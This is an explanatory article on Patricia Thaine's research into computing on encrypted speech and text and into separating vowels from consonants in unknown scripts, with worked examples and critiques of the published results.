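# Patricia Thaine's research on privacy-preserving language processing and the decipherment of unknown scripts

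## Thaine's path at Toronto and the encryption her work relies on

Patricia Thaine is a computer scientist who has worked on two problems in natural language processing (NLP), the computer analysis or production of human language. The first is how to tell which letters in an undeciphered script are vowels and which are consonants from their arrangement alone. The second is how to run a program on private recordings and documents while they stay encrypted. She did most of this research as a graduate student at the University of Toronto, with the computer scientist Gerald Penn, and she co-founded Private AI, a company that removes personal information from data.

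A message may contain a name, an address or a diagnosis, and the accent or phrasing may identify the speaker even when the content is harmless. Thaine made this point in the abstract of a May 2019 talk, the University of Toronto's *Lecture* (2019). She added that organisations often encrypt data in storage and in transit, but have to decrypt it before an ordinary NLP program can process it. An intruder, a curious employee or the company that runs the servers can then read it. In an interview for Datacast's *Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Processing with Patricia Thaine* (2020), she said that a voice carries more personal data than text does, and gave education, gender and socio-economic background as examples.

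### From lost languages to privacy

Thaine left a degree in English literature at Concordia University after a year, and linguistics later led her to her first programming class, at McGill University. She told Datacast that the professor who became her adviser at Toronto had offered her projects on lost languages, which she had always wanted to work on, and that she accepted at once. She started graduate study there in 2013 and received her master's degree in 2015, according to the University of Toronto's *Alumna Patricia Thaine turns passion for finding patterns in language into career*. She then began doctoral research on privacy-preserving NLP. Penn co-wrote twelve of the fourteen publications she lists on her university page, *Patricia Thaine*. As of the page's latest entry, in February 2024, she described herself as a doctoral candidate on professional leave. She was also chief executive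 of Private AI at the time. Jonathan Niednagel took over that post in August 2025, as Graciano (2025) announced in *Private AI Welcomes Jonathan Niednagel as CEO*.

Her early papers range widely. In 2016 she and Penn surveyed acoustic forensics, the study of sound recordings as evidence, for an Interpol symposium in Lyon. She later told the University of Toronto that this work made her understand why privacy constraints were so important. Also in 2016, she co-wrote a four-author paper, with Frank Rudzicz as first author, on using neural networks to relate the sound of speech to the mouth movements that produce it. In *Medstory* (2017), Sultanum, Thaine and colleagues proposed a way to display the narrative notes in medical records that keeps the text at the centre of the screen.

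From 2020 she also helped to build a research community around the subject. She was one of four editors of *Proceedings of the PrivateNLP 2020* (Feyisetan, Ghanavati and colleagues, 2020), the papers from the first workshop, held in Houston that February. She also co-edited the proceedings of the next four workshops, the last in 2024. At the 2023 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (EACL), she and four others presented a tutorial for NLP researchers new to the field. *Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Processing* (Habernal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) describes its contents: membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data), differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and federated learning.

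### Four things to protect

Most of those techniques were already part of a scheme that Thaine and Penn presented as a poster in Ottawa in 2019 and at the Houston workshop the next year. *Perfectly Privacy-Preserving AI* (Thaine and Penn, 2020) describes the poor options developers face. They can train a model on sensitive data and leave it open to attack, or they can test it on data too narrow to show how well it works. Some models never get built. The poster sets out four "pillars" of privacy, which an undated guide from Private AI defines. The first three protect the people whose data the system uses. Nobody should be able to reconstruct the training data, and only the user should see what they put into the model and what comes out. The fourth protects the company that built the model, which nobody should be able to steal, including its weights, the numbers set during training.

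The danger to training data is easy to underrate, because a finished model contains no obvious copy of anything. Thaine and Penn point to an experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues planted one sentence with a made-up social security number in a standard collection of English text, then trained a small model to predict the next character. They measured how far the model had memorised the number with a quantity called exposure:

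exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

The rank is the true secret's position in a list of every possible secret, ordered from most to least probable under the model. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the true number is first in the list, exposure is about 30; if it is halfway down, exposure is 1, and almost nothing has leaked. Exposure peaked after about ten passes through the data, when the model's error on unseen text was lowest, so a developer who stops training at that point keeps the version with the highest exposure.

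For this problem the Private AI guide recommends differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect a result. Thaine and Penn give the usual definition. A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one element, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, adding or removing one person's record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5 per cent. Developers achieve this in training by limiting each example's influence and adding random noise to each weight update. The guide also describes PATE, a method that trains several models on separate portions of the data and releases an answer when most of them agree, so that the answer does not depend on one person's record.

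For inputs and outputs, the guide suggests other tools. One is homomorphic encryption, which lets another party add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Another is secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other compute a joint result from disguised inputs. Hospitals have used this method to diagnose genetic disease from patients' genomes without showing one another the genomes. The third is federated learning, which keeps data on the user's own device and sends out only changes to the model's weights. Those changes can reveal the data, so the guide describes federated learning as private only when it is combined with differential privacy and multiparty computation.

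The model is harder to protect. Its owner can encrypt it before placing it in the cloud, but this requires much more computation, and a determined customer may still work backwards from its outputs. Applying differential privacy to the outputs makes that harder but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. In the Datacast interview, Thaine said that researchers had paid less attention to protecting models than to protecting data.

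No single technique meets all four requirements, so the guide proposes combinations, the simplest being homomorphic encryption with differential privacy. It acknowledges that neither researchers nor industry had yet met all four. It also mentions three alternatives that lack robust mathematical guarantees: secure enclaves (sealed-off areas of a processor), synthetic data, and de-identification, which removes or replaces details that could reveal whom the data is about. Private AI came to sell de-identification, but Thaine's own technical papers on privacy mostly build on homomorphic encryption.

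### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

The arrangement has two parties, a client and a server. The client, say a clinic with recordings of its patients, holds the data and the secret key. It encrypts the readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext and sends that to the server. The server's operator runs a computation on the ciphertext without the key and returns an encrypted result that only the client can decrypt. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Computing while blindfolded* compares the ciphertext to a locked box with built-in gloves, where anyone can rearrange the contents but only the key holder can look inside.

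If E(a) stands for an encryption of the number a, the property that makes this work is

E(a) ⊕ E(b) → E(a + b)

E(a) ⊗ E(b) → E(a × b)

The circled signs stand for operations on ciphertexts, which may be very different from ordinary addition and multiplication. The arrows mean that the left side decrypts to the same number as the right. The two ciphertexts are rarely identical, because a secure scheme uses randomness to encrypt the same number differently each time.

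Cryptographers noticed in the 1970s that the RSA scheme allows multiplication on encrypted numbers, but not addition. In its basic form, RSA encrypts a number by raising it to a fixed power e. Since xᵉ × yᵉ = (xy)ᵉ, multiplying two ciphertexts gives the encrypted product of the original numbers. Schemes that allow both operations hide the message with a small random error, called noise, which grows as the computation goes on.

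A toy scheme shows how noise can spoil a calculation on encrypted data. The secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a bit, 0 or 1, the client adds it to a small random even number, the noise, and then adds a large multiple of 1,001. To decrypt, the client divides by 1,001 and reads an odd remainder as 1 and an even remainder as 0. Suppose two encryptions of 1 have small parts of 21 and 31. Multiplying the ciphertexts multiplies the small parts and gives 651, which is odd and below 1,001, so the client correctly reads 1. Multiplying by the first ciphertext again raises the small part to 13,671. The noise has now pushed it above the key, so dividing by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 658, which is even, and the client wrongly reads 0.

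Practical schemes use far larger numbers and different mathematics, but addition still adds little noise and multiplication adds a lot. The number of successive multiplications, or depth, matters most. Computing x⁸ by repeatedly multiplying by x takes seven in succession, while squaring three times takes three. Designers therefore try to keep the depth small and choose encryption settings in advance to allow for it.

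In 2009 Craig Gentry showed how to get around this limit by refreshing a noisy ciphertext. His method, which he called bootstrapping, encrypts the ciphertext a second time, then decrypts the inner layer while the outer one stays in place. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that a single refresh took up to 30 minutes in early tests, and that long afterwards a Google product manager said typical applications were still about 1,000 times slower than the same work on plaintext.

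Packing recovers some of the lost speed. Many schemes can encrypt a list of numbers as one ciphertext, with each number in its own slot. One encrypted addition of (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) then gives (11, 22, 33), and a real list may have thousands of slots without the addition taking any longer. Addition combines only numbers in matching slots, so adding the first number in a list to the second takes an extra step that shifts the list.

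Many of these schemes handle only whole numbers, so the client multiplies each decimal by a fixed scale and rounds. At a scale of 100, 3.14 becomes 314 and 2.5 becomes 250. Their product is 78,500, now at a scale of 10,000, which the client reads as 7.85. But arithmetic inside the encryption wraps around at a number called the plaintext modulus, as hours do on a clock. If the modulus is 65,537, a common choice, 78,500 becomes 12,963, and the client reads 1.2963 with no warning that the result is wrong. Every multiplication enlarges the scale, so keeping more decimal places leaves room for fewer successive multiplications before the result wraps around.

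### Why logarithms and ReLU are hard

A good deal of language processing fits within these limits. Averages, weighted sums and polynomials such as 3x² + 2x + 1 need only additions and multiplications. Most of the computation in a neural network layer consists of weighted sums. The activation function, the nonlinear function that the network applies to each layer's output, is harder to handle. A popular one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An ordinary program can do this by checking each number's sign, but a server that holds only ciphertext cannot, because encryption that revealed the sign would leak information about the data.

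Logarithms, which speech recognition uses to summarise the loudness of different frequencies, raise a similar difficulty. A polynomial can stand in for one, but only over a limited range. The series

ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − …

breaks down once x exceeds 1, and it converges slowly as x comes near 1. Better accuracy or a wider range takes a polynomial of higher degree, which means more multiplications in succession and more noise. In whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at 65,537, every function does equal some polynomial exactly, but the degree can be as high as 65,536, and even repeated squaring needs sixteen multiplications in a row to reach that.

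Secure two-party computation, the two-party case of secure multiparty computation, handles comparisons such as those in ReLU more easily than homomorphic encryption does. However, it usually requires both sides to exchange messages throughout the computation, whereas a client using homomorphic encryption can send its data and wait. Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one person, but it does not hide the data from whoever computes that result.

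Thaine's 2019 talk covered work from a homomorphic speaker-recognition model that Pathak and colleagues built in 2011 to her own attempt, with Sergey Gorbunov and Penn, to get past the polynomial limit. The three approximated activation functions such as ReLU and the S-shaped sigmoid without decrypting the input. According to the notes to the Datacast interview, their method works for any function, as long as the inputs stay within a fixed range.

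## Telling vowels from consonants in an unknown script

Thaine worked on lost languages before privacy, and her main result in that earlier work is a way to sort the letters of a text that nobody can read. In *Vowel and Consonant Classification through Spectral Decomposition*, Thaine and Penn (2017) asked which letters in such a text are vowels and which are consonants. They also asked whether the script has letters for vowels at all or is an abjad, a writing system whose letters stand only for consonants, such as those of Arabic and Hebrew.

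The same method applies to a simple substitution cipher, which consistently replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. In the 1930s, cryptogram solvers were already studying how to spot the vowels. Sorting letters into vowels and consonants narrows the choices for methods that try to match letters with sounds, but it does not reveal how any letter sounded.

The method relies on vowels and consonants appearing in different surroundings. In English, a letter between *t* and *n* is probably a vowel, as in *tan*, *ten*, *tin* and *ton*. A program can collect such facts without knowing the language.

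### From contexts to coordinates

The program first lists every p-frame in the text, that is, every pair formed by the character before a letter and the character after it. A space counts as a character. It then builds a table with a row for each p-frame and a column for each letter, and enters 1 if the letter ever occurs in that p-frame and 0 if it does not. Thaine and Penn use the phrase "the fat cat", which gives this table:

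| p-frame | t | h | e | f | a | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| space _ h | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t _ e | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h _ space | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| space _ a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f _ t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a _ space | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c _ t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The consonants *f* and *c* share a p-frame because both come between a space and an *a*. The letter *t* ends two words after an *a* but still gets a single 1, because the table doesn't record how often a letter occurs in a p-frame.

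The next step is singular value decomposition, which rewrites any table of numbers A as a product of three others:

A = UΣVᵀ

The columns of U have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of V's columns. Σ is zero except along its diagonal, which holds the singular values in descending order. The ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Each column of V contains one number per letter, and the columns that go with the largest singular values capture the most about the table. Thaine and Penn keep the top two, x and y, which give each letter two coordinates.

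V can also be computed from the table AᵀA, which has a row and a column for every letter and counts the p-frames that each pair of letters shares. The columns of V are the eigenvectors of AᵀA, so multiplying one of them by AᵀA changes its length but not the line it lies along.

A constructed example, much smaller than any real text, shows what happens. Suppose the vowels *a* and *e* share two p-frames, the consonants *k* and *m* share four, and all four letters share one more. The table of shared p-frames is then:

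| | a | e | k | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| e | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| k | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| m | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Its top two eigenvectors, with the letters in the same order, are approximately

x = (0.27, 0.27, 0.65, 0.65)

y = (0.65, 0.65, −0.27, −0.27)

The numbers in x all have the same sign, and they are larger for letters that occur in more p-frames. Since y is at right angles to x, the products of their entries for each letter must add up to zero, so y must have both positive and negative entries. The program sorts letters only by the sign of their entries in y, which here is positive for vowels and negative for consonants.

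The algorithm still has to determine which group contains the vowels, because reversing the sign of every entry in y would give an equally valid decomposition. Thaine and Penn assume that the most frequent letter is a vowel and label its group accordingly. They borrowed this assumption from an algorithm by the Soviet linguist B. V. Sukhotin.

They also multiplied x by y for each letter in 15 languages and added up the products separately for vowels and consonants. The two sums were the same size to twelve decimal places. They present this as a sign of numerical stability, but it follows from x and y being at right angles and would hold for any division of the letters. In the constructed example, the sums are 0.35 and −0.35, and grouping *a* with *k* and *e* with *m* instead gives two sums of zero. The empirical finding is that, in real languages, the sign of y almost exactly separates vowels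 from consonants.

### Tests on 26 readable scripts

Thaine and Penn tested the method on 26 writing systems, counting Old, Middle and Modern English separately. The samples came from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and the BBC World Service, and ranged from about 26,000 to 968,000 characters. On average, the method correctly classified 97.45 per cent of letter types, meaning distinct letters, each counted once however often it appears. Sukhotin's algorithm, published in 1962, scored 94.34 per cent on the same texts.

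Sukhotin's algorithm separates vowels from consonants using only addition and subtraction. *Suxotin's vowel identification algorithm* (Winstead, 2024) explains its premise that consonants tend to have vowels as neighbours, while vowels have neighbours of both kinds. The algorithm first treats every letter as a consonant and counts how often each one stands next to another letter. The letter with the highest total becomes a vowel. Every other letter then loses twice the number of times it stands next to that vowel, and the process repeats until no total is above zero. In *banana*, *a* has five contacts, *n* has four and *b* has one, so *a* becomes a vowel. All the contacts of *n* and *b* are with *a*, so their totals fall to −4 and −1, and the algorithm stops, having correctly identified *a* as the only vowel.

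Thaine and Penn's method scored 97 per cent on Italian, against 82 for Sukhotin's, but did slightly worse than Sukhotin's on Swedish and Tagalog. Its lowest score was 89 per cent, on French, where it misclassified the rare vowels *ë*, *ï*, *œ* and *ù* as consonants. Thaine and Penn had set some writing systems aside during development to avoid tuning the method to its own test. The method scored 100 per cent on Hungarian, 99 on Vietnamese and 95 on Serbian, the three held-out systems in this comparison.

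The published score of 99 per cent for Vietnamese seems to measure the split with the labels corrected. Vietnamese was the only one of the 26 systems to break the labelling rule. Its most frequent letter is *n*, mainly because Thaine and Penn counted each accented form of a vowel as a separate letter. If the rule had been applied literally, the two groups would have been swapped and only about 1 per cent of the letters would have been labelled correctly. The overall average would then be about 93.7 per cent, slightly below Sukhotin's.

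They also removed ambiguous letters such as the English *y* by hand before scoring. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but someone working on an unknown script would not know which letters to remove.

Accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of context. It fell to 89.06 per cent when bigrams, which record only one neighbouring letter, replaced p-frames. Using the two preceding letters gave 96.24 per cent. The length of the text matters less, and accuracy held up in samples as short as about 500 different words, or 4,000 words of running text. For shorter texts, Thaine and Penn thought Sukhotin's algorithm might still be the better choice.

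### Earlier claims to the same result

In 1983 Cleve Moler and Donald Morrison had already applied singular value decomposition to this problem, using a table of how often each pair of letters occurs together. Their method leaves 29 letters unclassified in Thaine and Penn's French sample and 40 in their Vietnamese sample.

In 2009, John Goldsmith and Aris Xanthos found what Thaine and Penn call essentially the same method. They worked with phonemic transcriptions, which record sounds rather than spelling, computed the eigenvectors directly and used bigrams. They tested the method on one collection of Finnish words and misclassified only *q*, as Thaine and Penn later did. Thaine and Penn's 2017 paper added p-frames and evidence that the method works across many scripts.

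It also cast doubt on the earlier explanation of why the method works. Goldsmith and Xanthos had described the method as cutting a graph in which links join letters that share contexts, and the best cut breaks the fewest links. Thaine and Penn removed every context shared by a vowel and a consonant, so that a cut between the two groups would break no links. This should have made the task easy if the method simply found the cut that broke the fewest links, but accuracy fell to 89.08 per cent. Thaine and Penn offered no theory of their own and described their discovery of the method as entirely experimental.

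The best-known recent attempt at the problem was by Young-Bum Kim and Benjamin Snyder, who trained a statistical model on known writing systems and applied it to one it had not seen. In 2013 they reported 98.85 per cent accuracy across 503 alphabets. Thaine and Penn objected that this figure counted every occurrence of a letter, so a program could score well by getting the common letters right. Their own method reached 99.39 per cent by that measure on its 26 scripts.

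Thaine and Penn's more serious objection was to the texts. All 503 samples came from the Bible, and many were translations of the same verses, so the same names and related words appeared in both the training material and the supposedly unknown script. A real decipherer could not count on that advantage. Kim and Snyder had also labelled one of two similar Russian signs a consonant and the other a vowel, although neither sign is really a consonant or a vowel. Kim and Snyder had not released their code or settings, so Thaine and Penn could not run the two methods side by side.

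### Does the script write vowels?

To find out whether a script is an abjad, Thaine and Penn first treat it as an ordinary alphabet and have the program divide its letters into supposed vowels and consonants. Every letter in an abjad is a consonant, so this division is false, and they devised two tests to detect that.

One test compares the contexts in which letters occur, this time counting how often. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of proportions p differs from another, q:

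D(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

Thaine and Penn make every term positive before adding, and write the result as |D|. Their score is

N = Σ |D|(vowel‖vowel) − Σ |D|(vowel‖consonant)

where the sums run over all pairs of supposed vowels and all pairs of a supposed vowel with a supposed consonant. They calculated N for samples of roughly 5,000 words. All 24 alphabets scored above −100, the lowest being Italian at −90. The five abjads (Arabic, Aramaic, Farsi, Hebrew and Urdu) scored between −186 and −225.

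The separation is clear, but their explanation for it is hard to reconcile with the formula. They say that in abjads the supposed vowels are less like one another, and more like the consonants, than in alphabets. Both differences would raise N, yet the abjads have the lowest scores. N sums pairs without averaging them, so it also depends on how many letters are in each group, which may explain part of the result.

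The other test works only for scripts that put spaces between words. It measures the share of words that contain no letter classified as a vowel. Such words are rare in an alphabet, apart from abbreviations and misprints. They made up between 1.97 and 3.75 per cent of the text in the five abjads, while the highest figure for an alphabet was 0.63 per cent, for Abkhaz. Thaine and Penn put the boundary at about 1 per cent.

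Since most abjads write related languages, a test could be detecting the language family rather than the type of script. Maltese is a useful check because it is a Semitic language, like Arabic and Hebrew, but is written in an alphabet with vowels. Both tests classified it as an alphabet. Thaine and Penn also made an artificial abjad by deleting the vowels from English. Its score of −168 on the divergence test correctly identified it as an abjad, but only 0.19 per cent of its words lacked a supposed vowel, so the word test misclassified it as an alphabet. They suggested using the share of words without a supposed vowel or the share without a supposed consonant, whichever is larger. That raises the figure to 0.69 per cent, which is still short of the boundary and barely above the figure for Abkhaz.

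This failure bears on the Voynich manuscript, a book in a script that nobody has read. In 2011 Sravana Reddy and Kevin Knight used a statistical model to sort the letters in part of it into two classes. Every word had any number of letters from one class followed by a single letter from the other. They thought the most likely explanation was several consonants followed by a vowel, and concluded that the script was an abjad. Thaine and Penn consider their word test implicit in that analysis. But if the final letters are vowels, every word has one, and the 1 per cent rule would class the script as an alphabet. The test can't settle which it is, because it misjudges English written without vowels, and the paper gives no score for the manuscript.

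The experiments used only scripts that people could already read, because the answers had to be checked. The method also assumes that each sign stands for a single vowel or consonant. Braović, Krstinić and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Computational Approaches*, give the rule of thumb that alphabets have no more than 36 signs, while pure syllabaries, whose signs stand for syllables, have between 40 and 90. They note that scholars usually class the Bronze Age scripts of Crete and Cyprus as syllabaries, which the method does not cover. Thaine and Penn suggested extending it to syllabaries in future. They also left open how to tell numerals from letters and how to match capitals with their lower-case forms.

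### Later versions and the state of decipherment

Thaine and Penn presented the method again in Brest in June 2018, at a conference on writing systems whose programme appears in Télécom Bretagne's *Graphemics in the 21st century*. The conference proceedings include the book version, which Thaine lists as "Vocalic and Consonantal Grapheme Classification through Spectral Decomposition". Yannis Haralambous edited the volume, and Fluxus Editions published it in November 2019, according to the typography site Fonts In Use.

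Winstead has since written his own version of the program. In *Vowel Identification Algorithms*, published under his username, jhnwnstd (2024), he compares it with Sukhotin's algorithm, most recently in a March 2026 update. Thaine and Penn's method had an F1 score of 0.942 and Sukhotin's had 0.919. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of supposed vowels that are vowels with the share of real vowels that the program finds. The collection covers 502 languages, but the scores are based on only the 32 for which Winstead has correct answers.

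His version differs from the original by labelling the group with the higher average frequency as vowels. Labelling was still a weak point, and using Sukhotin's algorithm as a check corrected swapped labels in 20 languages. A program that combines both methods and gives accented letters the same label as their plain forms scored 0.965.

Computational decipherment has recently advanced fastest on ciphers in known languages. In 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the security firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra a single blurry scan of a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026). AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes non-specialists doing similar work, which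 was once left to scholars and dedicated hobbyists. A correct solution to such a cipher produces sentences that a reader can recognise. Solutions for an unknown script in an unknown language can't be checked this way, and there is usually little text to study. Braović and colleagues put Cretan hieroglyphic in this hardest category, with fewer than 400 known inscriptions, most of them short. In an undated article from Long Now, the computer scientist Yannis Assael, who helped build a model that restores damaged Greek inscriptions, calls decipherment a matching problem, poorly suited to neural networks that need a lot of data. Even rongorongo, the script of Easter Island, had no convincing decipherment when that article appeared, although about 12,000 characters survive and scholars know a related living language.

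## Computing functions and speech features on encrypted data

Two of Thaine's papers from 2019 deal with functions that homomorphic encryption cannot compute directly. *Efficient Evaluation of Activation Functions over Encrypted Data*, written with Gorbunov and Penn, covers activation functions such as ReLU and the sigmoid. The other paper, written with Penn alone, deals with the logarithm used to prepare encrypted speech for recognition.

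Earlier researchers had mostly replaced functions that are hard to compute on encrypted data with easier ones, and Thaine and colleagues cite two examples. In 2016 Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues built CryptoNets, a neural network that squares each number where an ordinary network would apply ReLU. Squaring takes only one multiplication, and CryptoNets correctly read 99 per cent of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection. But squaring approximates ReLU poorly. It turns −3 into 9, for example, where ReLU gives 0. A developer therefore has to train the network with squares from the start and can't convert an existing one. Gilad-Bachrach's team didn't propose a replacement for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Ehsan Hesamifard and colleagues replaced it with a polynomial approximation, which they used to train a network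 on encrypted data.

Thaine, Gorbunov and Penn kept the original function and stored its values in a table. A program working on readable data would go straight to the right entry. A server can't identify that entry from encrypted input, so it has to do the same arithmetic on every entry, making the wrong ones come out as zero.

### Looking up an encrypted 4

Suppose the client sends an encrypted 4, and the server has a table of a function's values from f(1) to f(8). The server fills nine slots with copies of the encrypted 4, then subtracts 0 from the first, 1 from the second, and so on up to 8 from the ninth. One slot now contains an encrypted zero, but the server can't identify which one.

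The server needs the reverse, a list with only one nonzero slot. It copies its current list, rotates the copy by one place so that each number moves to the next slot and the last moves to the first, and multiplies the two lists slot by slot. It repeats this with the resulting list, rotating by two places, and then with that result, rotating by four.

| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
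| After subtracting | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| Rotate by 1, multiply | −16 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Rotate by 2, multiply | −96 | 144 | −96 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Rotate by 4, multiply | 0 | 0 | 0 | 576 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the end, each slot contains the product of eight of the nine original differences. In eight of the slots that product includes the zero. The fourth slot leaves it out and contains

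4 × 3 × 2 × 1 × (−1) × (−2) × (−3) × (−4) = 576

The server now has to turn 576 into 1, but it can't divide. The possible nonzero value in each slot is known in advance. For example, it is −5,040 in the first slot, 1,440 in the second and 576 in the fourth. Because arithmetic wraps around at the plaintext modulus, here 65,537, the server can multiply by an inverse instead of dividing. Multiplying 576 by 14,450 gives 8,323,200, which is one more than 127 × 65,537 and so wraps around to 1. The server prepares an inverse like this for every slot and multiplies each slot by its own inverse, which leaves a 1 in the fourth slot and zeros elsewhere.

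Finally, the server multiplies the first eight slots by f(1) through f(8) and the ninth by 0, then adds the results. The total is an encryption of f(4), which only the client can decrypt.

This takes five multiplications: three to isolate the slot, one by the inverses and one by the function's values. For a table of n values, where n is a power of two, the total is log₂ n + 2, so 1,024 values would need 12. The server could save one of these by multiplying the inverses and the function's values together beforehand, since it knows both.

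The procedure works like a lookup, but it evaluates a polynomial. It uses Lagrange interpolation, the standard formula for a polynomial that passes through a given set of points, here (0, 0), (1, f(1)) and so on up to (8, f(8)). The answer is exact at those points. If the input is outside the table, none of the differences is zero, so every slot contributes to the result and the client gets the polynomial's value, which may be far from the function's. For example, if the function gives 0 for zero and 1 for any positive number, the same nine slots return −8 instead of 1 for an input of 10, and the client gets no warning. The server can't check the range because it would have to compare numbers it can't read.

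Someone must therefore work out the input range and required precision beforehand. Thaine and colleagues scale decimals by a power of ten, so each extra decimal place makes the table about ten times longer. Inputs from −3 to 3 need 61 entries at one decimal place and 601 at two.

### How small the table can be

Thaine and colleagues timed the lookup on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory, at a 256-bit security level, meaning an attack should take about 2²⁵⁶ steps. Their tables had between 5 and 129 entries. No lookup took more than 250 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to table size.

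The number of multiplications rises only from four to nine over that range, so it is a poor guide to running time. One would expect growth in proportion to table size if each entry had its own ciphertext. Packing the entries into the slots of one ciphertext would avoid that growth, but the rotations would add computation that the formula leaves out. In CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate decimal arithmetic, rotations account for more than half of the total computation in running a neural network, according to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026).

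How long a table must be depends on how much rounding the network can tolerate. Thaine and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They applied their approximation to its two ReLU functions and one sigmoid. The loss, a measure of the network's error, was lowest when they cut values off after one decimal place, and they considered it still reasonable when they rounded to whole numbers. They also tested various precisions on an MNIST classifier with three ReLU functions, using 10,000 images.

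Over ten passes through the data, they counted 549,301,760 distinct inputs to the autoencoder's sigmoid before rounding, but only 52 and 6 at two levels of rounding. A table of 65 entries was therefore enough for that sigmoid. The count before rounding probably includes repeated inputs, because it is exactly 700,640 times the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. This doesn't affect the table's size, which depends on the count after rounding. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and a network for speech or text may need finer rounding.

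Thaine and her co-authors concluded that using homomorphic encryption for machine learning is less a machine-learning problem than a numerical one.

Even a malicious server operator learns nothing about the client's inputs from the ciphertexts, but the client can count on a correct answer only if the operator is "semi-honest", meaning that it follows the procedure but may try to learn what it can. A malicious operator could apply a different function or send back an encrypted zero, and the client could not tell from the result.

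### From a sound wave to cepstral coefficients

Speech recognition programs usually work from a summary of the sound instead of the raw wave. They often use cepstral coefficients, a short list of numbers that describes the sound spectrum of a brief stretch of speech. Thaine and Penn (2019), in *Extracting Mel-Frequency and Bark-Frequency Cepstral Coefficients from Encrypted Signals*, set out to compute these coefficients without decrypting the recording or any intermediate value. The mel and Bark scales space frequencies roughly as people hear them.

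The usual computation cuts the recording into overlapping frames, each about 25 milliseconds long, and puts every frame through five steps:

| Step | What it produces | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier transform | The frequencies present in the frame | Weighted sums |
| Energy | The strength of each frequency | Squares and addition |
| Mel or Bark filters | The energy in each of a few dozen bands | Weighted sums |
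| Logarithm | A scale closer to perceived loudness | Not a polynomial |
| Cosine transform | The cepstral coefficients | Weighted sums |

Three of the steps are linear and the energy step needs only multiplication and addition, so the logarithm is the only real obstacle. Thaine explained how her code handles the Fourier transform in Private AI's *Part 2*, a guide she first posted in September 2019. She avoided complex numbers by computing two ordinary sums for each frequency k:

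C(k) = Σ x(n) cos(2πnk/N)

S(k) = Σ x(n) sin(2πnk/N)

Here N is the number of samples in the frame, and x(n) is the sample at position n, counting from 0. The cosines and sines don't depend on the recording, so the server can calculate them in advance and leave them unencrypted.

In a made-up frame of four samples, 3, 5, 1 and 2, the cosines for k = 1 are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the sines are 0, 1, 0 and −1. C is then 3 − 1 = 2 and S is 5 − 2 = 3, so the energy is 2² + 3² = 13. A server can do all of these calculations on encrypted samples. In longer frames, most of the cosines and sines are decimals, so Thaine scaled and rounded them too.

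On a laptop, at a 128-bit security level, the transform took 46.5 seconds for 100 frames. If Thaine gave the frame lengths in milliseconds, as is usual, 100 frames cover about one second of sound, and this step alone took about 46 times as long as the sound itself. She noted that the work could run in parallel and thought graphics processors might make it practical in the cloud.

Cepstral coefficients also require division, so her code can store a number as a fraction, with an encrypted numerator and an encrypted denominator. This postpones the division until the client decrypts the result, but addition then takes more computation. Adding a/b to c/d gives (ad + bc)/bd, which requires three multiplications and leaves a larger denominator. In their work on activation functions, Thaine and her co-authors had considered tracking a denominator in the same way. They called this simple in the short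 term but potentially problematic in the long term, and used inverses instead.

Thaine and Penn introduced an approximation of the logarithm that works over any interval on which the logarithm is defined and bounded. The interval can't include zero, where the logarithm falls without limit, so complete silence has to be represented by a small positive value.

The table lookup also requires a bounded interval, but speech would need a very long table. Two sounds 60 decibels apart differ in energy by a factor of a million. A table with an entry for every whole number in between would have far more entries than the number of distinct values a modulus of 65,537 allows. Scaling the recording down before encryption would shorten the table but erase the quieter sounds.

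Precision therefore matters for recognition, and Thaine and Penn tested how much a recogniser needs. They used TIMIT, a collection of English sentences read aloud, and looked for the precision at which the word error rate remained accurate. The word error rate is the number of words that a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

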